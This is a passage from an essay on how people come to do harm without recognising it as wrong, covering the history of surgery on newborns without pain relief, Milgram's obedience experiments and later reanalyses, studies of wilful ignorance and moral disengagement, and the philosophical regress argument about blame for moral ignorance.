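Psychologists had been pricking babies with pins since the First World War. Chamberlain (1999) describes many of these experiments in *Babies Don't Feel Pain*. He was a campaigner who believed that people can remember being born, so his descriptions of the experiments are more useful than some of his conclusions. In 1917 Mary Blanton watched newborns at Johns Hopkins University as staff took their blood and lanced their infections. When someone drew blood from a baby's big toe, the baby brought up the other foot and pushed. Pinpricks on the wrist made half the sleeping babies move the hand and forearm. Blanton concluded that newborns' reflexes and instincts were more complex than anyone had thought.

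In the 1920s, two researchers named Sherman stuck needles into newborns' cheeks, thighs and calves, and found that the babies reacted more and more readily over their first twelve days. This suggested that sensitivity to pain develops after birth. But the mothers had all received anaesthetic drugs during labour, a fact the Shermans did not mention, so the babies may have reacted more readily because the drugs were wearing off.

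The most influential study was Myrtle McGraw's, published in 1941. She pricked seventy-five children with a blunt safety pin at intervals between birth and the age of four, ten times each on the head, trunk, arms and legs. After about 2,000 observations, she reported that a few babies did not respond in their first hours or days. Most cried and moved their whole bodies, and some may also have shown a local reflex. McGraw concluded that newborns had a weak sense of pain for the first week or so, because the cerebral cortex was too undeveloped for them to tell where a pain came from.

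Her evidence does not support this conclusion. She recorded how precisely babies moved when a blunt pin touched them, but a baby who can't direct its arm towards its leg may still be in pain. Like the Shermans, McGraw also ignored any anaesthetics the mothers had received. Kanwaljeet Anand, the paediatrician who did most to overturn the old view, later pointed out that a pinprick may not injure tissue. Even if McGraw had been right about pins, doctors could have concluded little from that about opening a baby's chest. Textbooks nevertheless adopted her conclusion.

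The idea predates McGraw. In *Infant Pain Denial*, Leticia Fernández-Fontecha (2025) traces it from 1890 to 1950 through the child study movement, behavioural psychology and paediatrics, and argues that rivalry between these disciplines shaped each one's account of children's pain.

### Jeffrey Lawson

Jeffrey Lawson was born prematurely in 1985 and weighed 1 pound 11 ounces (about 765 grams). Surgeons cut into his neck and chest, opened him from the breastbone round to the backbone, forced his ribs apart and tied off his ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart. He was conscious throughout, and the only drug he received was pancuronium, which paralysed him. He died about a month later.

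According to the AVMA's *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (2001), a neonatologist had assured Jill Lawson that her son would have an anaesthetic. She learned from his medical records that he had not. When she asked for an explanation, the anaesthetist told her, "It has never been shown that premature babies have pain."

Lawson began publishing accounts of the operation in 1986. After the Washington Post covered the story, other parents came forward with similar accounts. Doctors had discussed the practice in their own journals for decades, but few people outside medicine knew of it. The assurance she received suggests that at least one doctor knew what a parent would think of the truth, though he may have been mistaken about what his colleagues would do.

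### Anand's trials

Anand was studying how babies' hormones and metabolism respond to surgery when he found that their stress response was about three times as strong as an adult's. This surprised him, he recalled in the Bernard Becker Medical Library's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* (2019).

He and two colleagues then ran a randomised trial, published in 1987, whose summary Anand (2019) reprinted in *Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants*. The trial included sixteen premature babies having surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart. All of them received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, the usual practice, and eight also received fentanyl, an opioid. The eight without fentanyl had much larger rises in adrenaline, other stress hormones, blood sugar and lactate. They broke down more muscle over the next few days and had more trouble with circulation and metabolism.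 They also needed more help with breathing after surgery, although doctors had feared that opioids would stop babies from breathing.

The trial included only sixteen babies, and the researchers claimed no more than that fentanyl "may be associated with" a better recovery. But they had assigned the drug at random, and fentanyl, a painkiller, had prevented most of the stress response. In a second trial, of thirty-six newborns, the anaesthetic gas halothane also reduced the stress response.

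Later in 1987 Anand and the anaesthetist Paul Hickey reviewed about two hundred studies in the New England Journal of Medicine. The article, reprinted as *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988), addressed the old arguments in turn. The argument about myelin failed because adults also feel pain through nerve fibres with little or no myelin. A lack of myelin only slows the signal, which has a shorter distance to travel in a baby. Anand and Hickey's source for the point about adults dated from 1975, so doctors could have found this flaw without studying babies.

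There was also evidence against the claim that babies' reactions were mere reflexes. In one trial, 90 per cent of circumcised newborns behaved differently for more than twenty-two hours afterwards, compared with 16 per cent of uncircumcised ones. In a similar study, babies given a local anaesthetic did not show these changes. A reflex should not affect a baby's behaviour for that long. The changes also implied some kind of memory, although Anand and Hickey admitted that the evidence for lasting memories of pain in infants was only anecdotal.

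They also conceded that their data could not show whether a newborn experiences pain as an older child does. But the stress was real and harmful whatever one thought about consciousness. Doctors who doubted that babies felt pain therefore still had a reason to anaesthetise them, because they already wanted their patients to survive.

In a trial that Anand and Hickey published in 1992, thirty newborns having heart surgery received deep anaesthesia with the opioid sufentanil, followed by a day of continuous opioids. Fifteen others received lighter anaesthesia with halothane and morphine, then morphine and a sedative at intervals. Four of the fifteen died after the operation, while none of the thirty did. If the treatment had made no difference, the chance of all four deaths falling in the smaller group would have been less than one in a hundred.

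The trial compared two kinds of anaesthesia, so it can't show how many babies had died because they were given none. The groups also received different drugs, and halothane may have harmed some of the fifteen. The trial did weaken the old fear that deep anaesthesia was too dangerous. The Harvard Crimson's *Deep Anaesthesia Safe For Infants* noted that earlier drugs had often caused heart and breathing problems, so doctors in the 1950s had reason for that fear.

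### A quick change of policy and a slow change of practice

In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics declared that it was no longer ethical to operate on premature babies without anaesthetics. The parents' campaign and Anand's results reached the profession at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which had more influence. Anand remembered that his colleagues' first response was lukewarm. Newspapers then cited his work to accuse doctors of disgraceful conduct, but later printed apologies. When the survey of British and Irish anaesthetists was repeated seven years later, all of them said that newborns felt pain.

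Practice changed much more slowly for smaller procedures. In a 1993 survey of family doctors in Ontario, 43 per cent performed circumcisions, and only a quarter of those used an anaesthetic. Half still thought anaesthetics unsafe for babies. *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia* reports that a baby in intensive care today undergoes about ten painful procedures a day and receives specific pain relief for fewer than a quarter of them, even counting comforting measures such as holding the baby against its mother's skin. In the Nigerian survey that cites the British figures, every health worker agreed that newborns feel pain, but fewer than a fifth of the doctors recognised that drawing blood from a vein or suctioning the airway hurts them.

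Some of this caution is reasonable. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates* describes the only large randomised trial of continuous fentanyl for premature babies on ventilators. The drug reduced pain from particular procedures over the first three days, but it did not relieve the prolonged pain of ventilation, and more of the babies who received it still needed a ventilator after a week. Fentanyl helped Anand's patients through surgery, but it may do little for a baby who spends weeks in intensive care.

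### Why the crying was not enough

These doctors already believed that babies mattered and that causing needless pain was wrong. Their mistake was largely factual, which helps explain why they corrected it so quickly. They also had little to lose by admitting it. A surgeon could start using fentanyl without giving up an income, as Newton would have had to, or a faith, as Kopelev eventually did. But surgeons did have to accept that they had hurt a great many babies, and Anand told Gizmodo that his career had suffered because he kept drawing attention to the subject.

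It is strange that anyone needed hormone tests, since babies scream when they are cut. But during surgery, the paralysing drug prevented the screaming. Premature babies are often too weak to flinch, and a baby with a tube down its throat makes no sound. Babies also cry when they are cold or wet, so a doctor could always find another explanation. Even when the signs were plain, doctors had learned to call them reflexes. *The fetal pain paradox*, an article that argues for recognising pain before birth, says clinicians disregarded what they could see because neurology had supposedly shown that newborns couldn't feel pain.

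*Researchers Study Babies’ Sensitivity to Pain* (1987), a Los Angeles Times article, describes an editorial that the neonatologist Anne Fletcher wrote to accompany the 1987 review. She quoted the common assumption that newborns feel little or no pain and asked, "Assumed by whom?" People at the bedside, she said, saw babies flinch. Fletcher thought the neglect arose because much of the research had appeared in journals that newborn specialists did not normally read, not because of barbarism or indifference. But if people at the bedside already knew that babies felt pain, they hardly needed the journals. They seem to have lacked a way to make their observations count as evidence against the assumption.

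The anaesthetist's reply to Jill Lawson shows how the burden of proof had worked. He was right in the strict sense that nobody can prove what a baby feels. Nobody can prove what an adult feels either, but adults can say that they are in pain, and doctors normally believe them. The profession's own definitions favoured people who can speak. *Terminology matters* (Canepa, Raffini and Ramenghi, 2024) points out that the notes to the International Association for the Study of Pain's 1979 definition of pain said each person "learns the application of the word" through early injuries. A newborn has not yet had the chance to learn the word.

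Babies have the same kinds of nerves as adults and react to injury in similar ways, so it was sensible to start by assuming that surgery hurts them. This assumption also risked less harm, at least where a safe drug existed, because giving some babies a drug they didn't need would be better than opening babies' chests while they were awake, paralysed and in pain.

But moving the burden of proof would not have settled what to do when the drugs might kill the baby. A doctor in 1950 who was certain that babies felt pain would still have had to weigh that pain against the risk of cardiac arrest. The profession needed a trial like Anand's, but for decades hardly anyone thought the question worth testing.

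The argument from memory was different because it combined a factual claim, that babies forget operations, with a moral assumption, that forgotten pain doesn't matter. Few surgeons would have accepted that assumption about an adult. They would not have paralysed a man with severe amnesia and operated on him awake just because he would forget it by the evening.

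## What experiments show about doing harm with a clear conscience

Psychologists and economists can change one detail of a situation and see whether volunteers stop doing harm, provided the harm is small or fake. Nobody can rerun John Newton's voyages or Lev Kopelev's winter in Ukraine this way.

### Milgram's shock machine

In August 1961, while Adolf Eichmann was on trial in Jerusalem, the psychologist Stanley Milgram began a series of experiments at Yale University. The first published report was *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963). Forty men came to the laboratory for $4.50 each, believing they were helping with a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher". The "learner" was a mild-mannered accountant working for Milgram.

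The teacher watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair and attach an electrode to his wrist. In the next room, the teacher received a sample shock of 45 volts and then tested the learner's memory for pairs of words. For each wrong answer he had to press the next of thirty switches, which went up to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". No current reached the learner, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

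A teacher who wanted to stop heard up to four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If he still refused, the session ended. Yale psychology students who read a description of the procedure predicted that about one person in a hundred would go to the end. Of the 40 men, 26 went to the end, and none stopped before 300 volts.

Few of them seemed to have a clear conscience at the time. They sweated, trembled, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen laughed nervously, and three had uncontrollable laughing fits. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as involving a demand that seems immoral and inner conflict over whether to comply. Someone who obeys in this sense is closer to Patrick Henry, who kept slaves though he could not justify it, than to Newton, who had no scruples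 about selling slaves.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment by May 1962. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results from his handwritten records. These are some of them:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| The learner pounds on the wall but does not cry out | 26 of 40 |
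| The learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves and can only be phoned | 9 of 40 |
| One experimenter says to stop and another says to go on | 4 of 20 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
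| The participant chooses the strength of each shock | 1 of 40 |

Across 21 versions, 323 of 740 participants (43.6 per cent) went to the end. The other two versions measured something different, because obeying the experimenter meant stopping. In one of them, the experimenter told participants to stop while the learner begged to continue, and all twenty stopped.

Whether the experimenter told people to raise the voltage had the strongest effect. When participants could choose the voltage themselves, almost nobody used the top switch, so most were not looking for an excuse to hurt someone. Distance from the victim also made a large difference, which may help explain how Eichmann's office could organise deportations so smoothly.

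These comparisons are rough. Milgram ran the versions one after another over nine months, so some of the differences may come from who volunteered for each. The experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prods. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique, Milgram had also refined the procedure beforehand to produce high compliance. We therefore can't infer from his figures what share of people would obey harmful orders in general.

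### Why participants continued

Milgram thought obedience was an impulse strong enough to override "training in ethics, sympathy, and moral conduct". He later proposed that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they feel responsible to the authority but no longer feel responsible for their own actions. Critics often call this blind obedience.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012) that the participants were far from blind, since they plainly heard the learner, agonised over him and tried to talk their way out. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues likewise found in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018) that people tried to help a computer-generated learner by stressing the correct answer as they read out the choices. Haslam and Reicher think people continued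 because they identified with the experimenter and thought his scientific work worthwhile, an explanation they call engaged followership.

Their best evidence comes from the prods. Participants often gave way to "The experiment requires that you continue", but typically refused at the fourth prod, when the experimenter said they had no choice. The procedure may produce some of this contrast, because only people who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney describe their own controlled experiment, which deals with this problem. It used a much milder task, and the appeal to the needs of the experiment again worked best.

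Other evidence for engaged followership is weaker. Reicher, Haslam and Smith, in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, had psychologists and students judge how strongly participants in fifteen versions of Milgram's experiment would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner. These judgements predicted obedience well. But physical closeness could also explain some of the differences in obedience, since participants, regardless of their views on science, would find the learner harder to ignore when holding his hand.

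Milgram's experiment in a shabby office in Bridgeport is weak evidence about whether prestige affected obedience. Haslam and Reicher also point out that obedience fell there, where participants had less reason to respect the research than at Yale. In Bridgeport, 19 of 40 went to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale. But when Milgram repeated the Yale version with different actors, 20 of 40 went to the end, so changing the actors lowered obedience almost as much as changing the building.

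Another difficulty is that even the fully obedient participants broke the rules of the supposed memory test. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to the original tapes of 136 complete sessions. For every shock, the teacher had to complete a sequence of five steps, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer afterwards. None of the fully obedient participants completed every sequence correctly. On average they broke the rules in 48.4 per cent of their sequences, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who eventually quit. The obedient participants' most common violation was to read the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not hear it and was bound to get another shock.

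Someone who kept going for the sake of science should have cared whether the test still worked. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter's silence about these lapses created a coercive atmosphere in which the stated rules no longer meant anything. But the tapes don't reveal motives, and a frightened man who believed in the study might also have rushed to get it over with.

### Did they believe in the shocks?

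Milgram reported that nearly all his participants had believed the shocks were real. When he asked them how painful the last few had been, the average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. But the question assumed the shocks had caused some pain, so it was a poor way to find out who had doubts.

Gina Perry, a historian of science, found a better test in Milgram's archive at Yale. His assistant Taketo Murata had compared how much shock people gave with how far they said they had believed the shocks were real. Perry and three colleagues reanalysed the data in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* and found that in 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed the shocks were real gave weaker ones on average than everyone else. Dolan (2019) reports in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* that the reanalysis used 656 questionnaires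 and that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

Interviews from the time support the same conclusion. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied recordings of 91 participants explaining themselves immediately after the experiment, and Jarrett (2017) summarises their findings in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*. Of the obedient participants, 72 per cent said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. Just under 60 per cent said they had been following instructions, and fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment.

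Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, replied that these interviews confirm and extend their theory. One participant's remark to the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me", expresses trust in him, but trusting a scientist to prevent harm is different from thinking that his science justifies it. Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, answered that participants continued for several reasons, and their evidence supports this better than it supports any single explanation.

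Doubt about whether the shocks were real can't fully explain why people obeyed. Those who had given a stranger 450 volts had a strong motive to say they never believed in the shocks, and may have sincerely come to think so. In Milgram's book *Obedience to Authority* (1974), just under half of the obedient participants said they had fully believed in the shocks, compared with a little over 60 per cent of the defiant ones. Many people therefore went to the end believing, by their own account, that the pain was real. Those who thought it was probably fake still risked another man's life.

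Later researchers have avoided some of these problems. Jerry Burger's replication, published in 2009, stopped at 150 volts, the point at which Milgram's learner usually first demanded to be let out. Seventy per cent of participants were ready to go further. Grzyb and Dolinski also stopped at 150 volts in their Polish study, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), and 36 of the 40 people in the standard role got that far. As in Milgram's experiments, participants in both studies may not have believed the shocks were real.

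The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar removed that doubt by having volunteers give each other real shocks. She reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of about 800 refused. Volunteers also felt less responsible and less guilty when they followed orders than when they chose freely, which gives some support to Milgram's idea of an agentic state. But the shocks were mild and the recipients had agreed to them, so a volunteer could reasonably think obeying was not wrong.

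### Choosing not to know

Milgram's participants could not check whether the learner was in pain. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang's 2007 paper, *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, describes an experiment in which people could click a button to learn how their choice would affect someone else.

A participant called the dictator chose between two options, A and B, which determined how much money he and an anonymous receiver got. In the ordinary version, the dictator could see that A paid him $6 and the receiver $1, while B paid them $5 each. In this version, 74 per cent chose B, giving up $1 so that the receiver could have $4 more (Spiekermann, 2013, *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*).

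Other dictators knew their own payments but not the receiver's. They knew that one of these two tables applied, with equal probability:

| Choice | Table 1: dictator / receiver | Table 2: dictator / receiver |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In the second table, A is better for both people. A fair-minded dictator would therefore want to know which table applied, and could find out for free by clicking the button. Yet 44 per cent did not click it. Of these, 86 per cent chose A for the $6, accepting an even chance that the receiver would get only $1. Among those who clicked and learned that the first table applied, only 25 per cent chose A.

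The original experiment was small, but *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result with a design in which even the experimenters did not know who had chosen what. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, later combined 56 comparisons involving 6,531 participants. It found that 40 per cent avoided the information, and that being able to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. People who chose to look were somewhat more generous than people who received the information automatically, presumably because the less generous had chosen not to look.

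Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people's preference for fairness is illusory, and that these people want to think of themselves as fair but will be selfish if they have an excuse. Spiekermann suggests that some people may instead sincerely believe they owe others less when they are unsure of the consequences. If so, they are acting on a principle, but it is a suspiciously convenient one, since they could remove the uncertainty with a click.

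A person who chooses not to press the button knows there is something they haven't found out. An experiment by the economist James Konow, which Spiekermann also describes, comes closer to producing a sincere mistake. Pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes, and Konow arbitrarily credited one person in each pair with more money per envelope. Both knew the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid person then divided their joint earnings and kept 59 per cent on average.

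Next, Konow asked the same people to divide money between two strangers who had done equal work at arbitrarily different rates of pay. They had nothing to gain this time, but they still tended to favour the better-paid stranger. Another group, who had not first divided money for themselves, split it evenly. People who had taken more than half seem to have come to believe that higher pay deserved a larger share, and then applied this rule to others. Spiekermann can't rule out that they instead felt some kinship with the stranger in their own position.

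If the first explanation is right, a few dollars can change someone's idea of fairness within minutes, and they will then apply the new idea even where they have no stake. That would be stronger evidence than any memoir for Newton's suspicion that self-interest had kept people from seeing the evil of the slave trade. A slave captain who reasoned as Konow's participants did could have thought the trade fair without avoiding any facts about it.

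### Bandura's moral disengagement

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, offered a general theory of how decent people can do harm. He thought that most people learn moral standards and avoid breaking them because they would condemn themselves if they did. He listed eight ways people switch off this self-condemnation, which he called moral disengagement.

Three of these mechanisms change how a person sees the act. Moral justification gives it a worthy purpose. Euphemistic labelling gives it a harmless name, as when Soviet officials called taking a family's last food "indisputable seizure". Advantageous comparison sets it beside something worse, as when Rolf-Heinz Höppner compared a quick-acting poison with starvation and found the poison humane.

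Two mechanisms reduce a person's sense of responsibility. The person can shift it onto a superior, as Eichmann tried to do at his trial, or share it with many others who each do a small part. A person can also ignore or play down the consequences, which is easier for an official who collects no figures on why children in his schools are dying. In the last two mechanisms, the perpetrator sees the victims as less than human or blames them for their own suffering.

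Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested two of these mechanisms in 1975. They told male students to punish groups for bad decisions with electric shocks, which were again fake. The students gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the strength of the shock, or when they had overheard an assistant call the group animalistic and rotten. They gave weaker shocks when he had called the group perceptive and understanding. This is evidence of cause and effect, but rotten people may also seem to deserve more punishment, so dehumanisation may not explain the insult's whole effect.

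Most later studies rely on questionnaires. In a 2014 review, Gianluca Gini, Tiziana Pozzoli and Shelley Hymel combined 27 samples totalling 17,776 children and teenagers. They found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression, meaning that differences in one account for about 8 per cent of the differences in the other. This correlation can't show whether the excuses come before the aggression or after it.

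It is also unclear whether the questionnaires measure disengagement. One of Bandura's items for children reads, "It is alright to fight to protect your friends." A child who agrees may be switching off a belief that fighting is wrong, or may believe that fighting for one's friends is right. Bandura's theory applies only to the first child, because the second has no contrary belief to switch off.

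### Violence as a duty

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai think most violent people resemble the second child. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014) they argue that perpetrators usually feel entitled or even obliged to hurt their victims. They connect this to four kinds of relationship that people everywhere try to maintain, using violence to protect the unity of a group, to enforce respect for rank, to get even, or to exact a penalty in proportion to an offence. A father who beats his son for insolence and a man who kills to avenge his brother both think they are doing what the relationship requires. Fiske and Rai don't think this makes the violence right.

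Bandura's first mechanism, moral justification, is similar, but his perpetrator starts out objecting to the harm and needs a justification to overcome that objection. For Fiske and Rai, a moral motive causes the violence in the first place. The two accounts therefore suggest different ways to prevent it. If Bandura is right, plain language and clear personal responsibility should restore the perpetrator's objection. If Fiske and Rai are right, he already believes the violence is right, and somebody has to change his mind about what morality requires.

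Their evidence is mainly examples from history and anthropology, some of them very persuasive. But examples can't establish that most violence is morally motivated, because nobody has drawn a fair sample of all violence. Their definition of morality is also very broad. If enforcing one's rank over someone counts as a moral motive, then much bullying is morally motivated by definition. And much of the evidence is what perpetrators said about themselves, often when they had something to excuse.

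Several people in the historical cases fit their theory well. Himmler told his officers that they had a moral right to kill, and Kopelev thought that taking grain was his revolutionary duty. Kopelev also had to suppress his pity, but pity is a feeling and not a moral belief, so this only resembles disengagement. Newton doesn't fit, because he did not think that the captives deserved to suffer or that he was obliged to make them suffer. Their suffering was a side effect of carrying them to market.

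### Whether perpetrators see their victims as human

Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham tested this disagreement experimentally in 2017. They reasoned that people who harm others for gain will find it easier if they think of their victims as less than human. In their view, people who want to punish wrongdoers don't need to do this, because only a human being can deserve blame and understand why he is suffering.

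Their five studies supported this. People who saw victims as less capable of thought and feeling were more willing to approve of sweatshops, animal experiments and drone strikes that kill civilians, but not of the death penalty or drone strikes that kill terrorists. In experiments with imagined cases, dehumanising descriptions made participants more willing to hurt a stranger for money, but not more willing to hurt one who had behaved immorally. When participants imagined punishing someone who had seemed to have little humanity, they came to see him as more human.

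Katrina Fincher, Nour Kteily and Emile Bruneau objected in 2018 that Rai and his colleagues had studied only one kind of dehumanisation, the denial of mental capacities. People can also dehumanise others by calling them vermin or savages. Kteily and Bruneau had earlier asked people to place various groups on a drawing of an ape turning into a man. Those who placed a group nearer the ape were more willing to support torturing or bombing its members, including as retaliation. Rai and his colleagues defended their narrower definition. They had a point, because a person who places an enemy near the ape may only be expressing hatred. But Fincher and her colleagues were right that the experiments leave open the possibility that some kinds of dehumanisation play a role in some kinds of moral violence.

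The psychologist Harriet Over questioned the idea of dehumanisation in 2021. She pointed out that propagandists who compare their victims to rats also call them criminals, traitors and conspirators, terms that apply only to people. Alexander Landry, Ram Orr and Kayla Mere then examined Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. In the years before the mass murder began, propagandists attributed human thoughts and feelings to Jews less and less. After it began, they described Jews as more capable of planning and intention. This suggests that dehumanisation may prepare people for killing, and that propagandists may portray the victims as cunning and wicked once they need to defend the killing. However, the study examined only propaganda, so it doesn't show what the killers believed.

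In his speech to SS officers at Posen, Himmler described the Slavs as animals and the Jews as saboteurs and agitators. This is close to what Rai and his colleagues would predict, since Himmler wanted to use the Slavs for their labour and thought he was defending Germany against the Jews.

### An hour in the laboratory and years of atrocity

Experiments are best at isolating causes. Konow could compare people who had just divided money for themselves with people who had not, but historians cannot compare Newton with a Newton who earned his living some other way. However, only a few dollars were at stake in Konow's experiment. A livelihood gives people a much stronger motive to deceive themselves, though a dying captive is also much harder to overlook than an underpaid stranger, so nobody can calculate from Konow's results how much a slave trader's income distorted his judgment.

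Milgram's participants also knew far less than most perpetrators do. They had just met the experimenter, who assured them that the shocks caused "no permanent tissue damage", and they had to decide within minutes. The policemen at Józefów could see that they were killing people, and most of them came back to do it again. Time gives some people a chance to reflect and refuse, but the pharmacist Karl Kretschmer used it to get accustomed to corpses.

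People who serve for years can also take the initiative, which a man pressing switches in a set order can hardly do. Haslam, Reicher and Birney cite historical research showing that when Himmler wavered over deporting the Jews of Hungary, Eichmann challenged him. Obedience can't explain a subordinate who wants to go further than his superior. Engaged followership explains him better, although the evidence that it explains Milgram's own participants is mixed.

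Milgram followed up with his participants by post for some months. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues read the replies for *'Happy to have been of service'* and were struck by how pleased people were to have taken part. Many had trembled and begged to stop during the experiment. Milgram had since told them that the learner was unhurt, which was a good reason to feel better. He had also told them that their discomfort had advanced human knowledge, and one wrote back urging him to continue because "every bit of goodness is needed".

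## What the cases share, and whether these people could have known better

In all seven historical cases, the people who did the harm had evidence of it, either firsthand or in documents. They differed in why they failed to judge it to be wrong, what they would have lost if they had, and what eventually stopped them.

| Case | Kind of error | What was visible | Who objected | Cost of recognition | What ended the error |
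|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Newton | Mainly perception | Captives in irons, revolts, deaths | The captives and a few writers | His income and his command | Probably new friends, a public campaign and a safe income |
| Quaker slaveholders | Mainly perception, though some leaders had doubts | Slaves in their own households | Fellow Quakers | Labour, money and harmony in the meeting | Decades of argument, a war and the threat of expulsion |
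| Heinrich Himmler | Principle, plus false beliefs about Jews | The killings he directed | People who asked him to spare Jews | His cause and his power | Nothing, but defeat ended the killing |
| Ordinary participants in the Holocaust | Fact, principle and perception in varying mixtures | People dying at close range | A few comrades and officers | Comrades' respect, a career, sometimes an ideology | Defeat ended the killing |
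| Lev Kopelev | Principle and fact | Hungry families, later corpses | The peasants and his father | His faith in the party | The exposure of Stalin's crimes and years of reflection |
| Canada's residential schools | Fact and principle | Sick, hungry and runaway children | Parents, pupils and Peter Bryce | Money, a policy and a sense of vocation | Rising costs, then testimony and lawsuits |
| Surgery on newborns | Mainly fact | Flinching and crying, unless a drug prevented them | Parents and some doctors | Admitting to having hurt many babies | Measurements, trials and a parents' campaign |

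Somebody objected in every case, but it was usually someone whose opinion the wrongdoers discounted. Newton did not think of his captives as moral critics. Canadian officials took parents' complaints as a sign of backwardness, and Kopelev had long dismissed his father's politics. Objectors did better when the wrongdoers recognised their standing, as the Quakers did John Woolman's and doctors did Kanwaljeet Anand's. Bryce is an exception. He was the government's own chief medical officer and had figures to support him, yet the government did far too little. But he was asking for a great deal of money, while Anand was asking surgeons to use a drug they already had.

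Money explains a good deal about Newton, the Quaker slaveholders and the hunger in the Canadian schools. It explains very little about Kopelev, who took other people's grain without getting rich and later lost almost ten years of freedom for an unrelated protest. Surgeons didn't profit from leaving babies in pain either. Counting faith, comradeship and self-respect as interests would extend the explanation to Kopelev, who had a great deal of faith to lose, but it would also make the explanation fit any case, because almost every belief serves some interest in this broad sense.

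Few of these people stopped because they saw they were doing wrong. Newton left the slave ships because of illness, decades before he confessed, and the grain campaign was long over when Kopelev went to the library to check his memories. Canada began closing its schools to save money. Only the Quakers and the doctors condemned a practice while still engaged in it and then gave it up. Both groups already accepted the principle they needed to judge it, and both had an organisation that could announce a new standard for everyone. The others probably found it easier to judge the practice once they no longer depended on it.

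### Errors that nobody has recognised

The table can include only errors that people later recognised, so we can't use it to estimate how often societies correct themselves. It also over-represents people who left diaries, letters and confessions, and is likely to miss people such as slave captains who never changed their minds and so had no reason to write a pamphlet about it.

This selection may even explain the most striking pattern in the cases, that somebody always objected. Societies often recognise an error because people objected to it, so any grave wrong that nobody has ever objected to is unlikely to be in the table.

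The seven cases also leave out mistaken objections. For a long time, almost everyone in many places condemned masturbation. Arpaly notes in *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”* that Immanuel Kant thought it worse than suicide and that the belief led to cruelty to children. To find out whether objections are a good sign of moral error, we would need a fair sample of disputed practices, including those that turned out to be harmless. Seven known wrongs can suggest where to look for an error, but we can't use them to estimate how likely we are to find one there.

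### The regress argument

Whether these people deserve blame for what they failed to see is a separate question. Levy's *Does moral ignorance excuse?* (2024) describes a heated debate about whether it is appropriate to blame people who did terrible things when such acts were widely accepted.

The case for excusing them starts from ordinary mistakes of fact. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, the philosopher Gideon Rosen (1999) imagines Ed, a walker who strays onto private land. If Ed carelessly missed clear signs, he is to blame for his ignorance and therefore for trespassing. If he watched for signs and still missed them, he has an excuse, even though he could have looked up the boundaries in the municipal office beforehand, because he only had to take the precautions an ordinarily prudent person would take.

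Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, who published a version of the argument in 1997, apply the same reasoning to moral mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out their premises in detail. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
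2. People can't choose their beliefs at will. They are therefore to blame for their ignorance only if it resulted from something they did or failed to do earlier, such as throwing away a warning unread, and only if they are to blame for that.
3. They are to blame for the earlier act only if they knew at the time that it was wrong. If they did not know, we have to ask whether they were to blame for that ignorance, and so return to step 1.
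4. The search can therefore end in blame only if it reaches a knowing fault, meaning an act that the person consciously believed to be wrong, all things considered.
5. All this applies to ignorance of moral principles as well as to ignorance of facts.
6. Ignorant wrongdoing rarely seems to begin with a knowing fault, and we can seldom tell whether it did. Most people who don't realise that they are doing wrong are therefore blameless, or at least we are not entitled to blame them.

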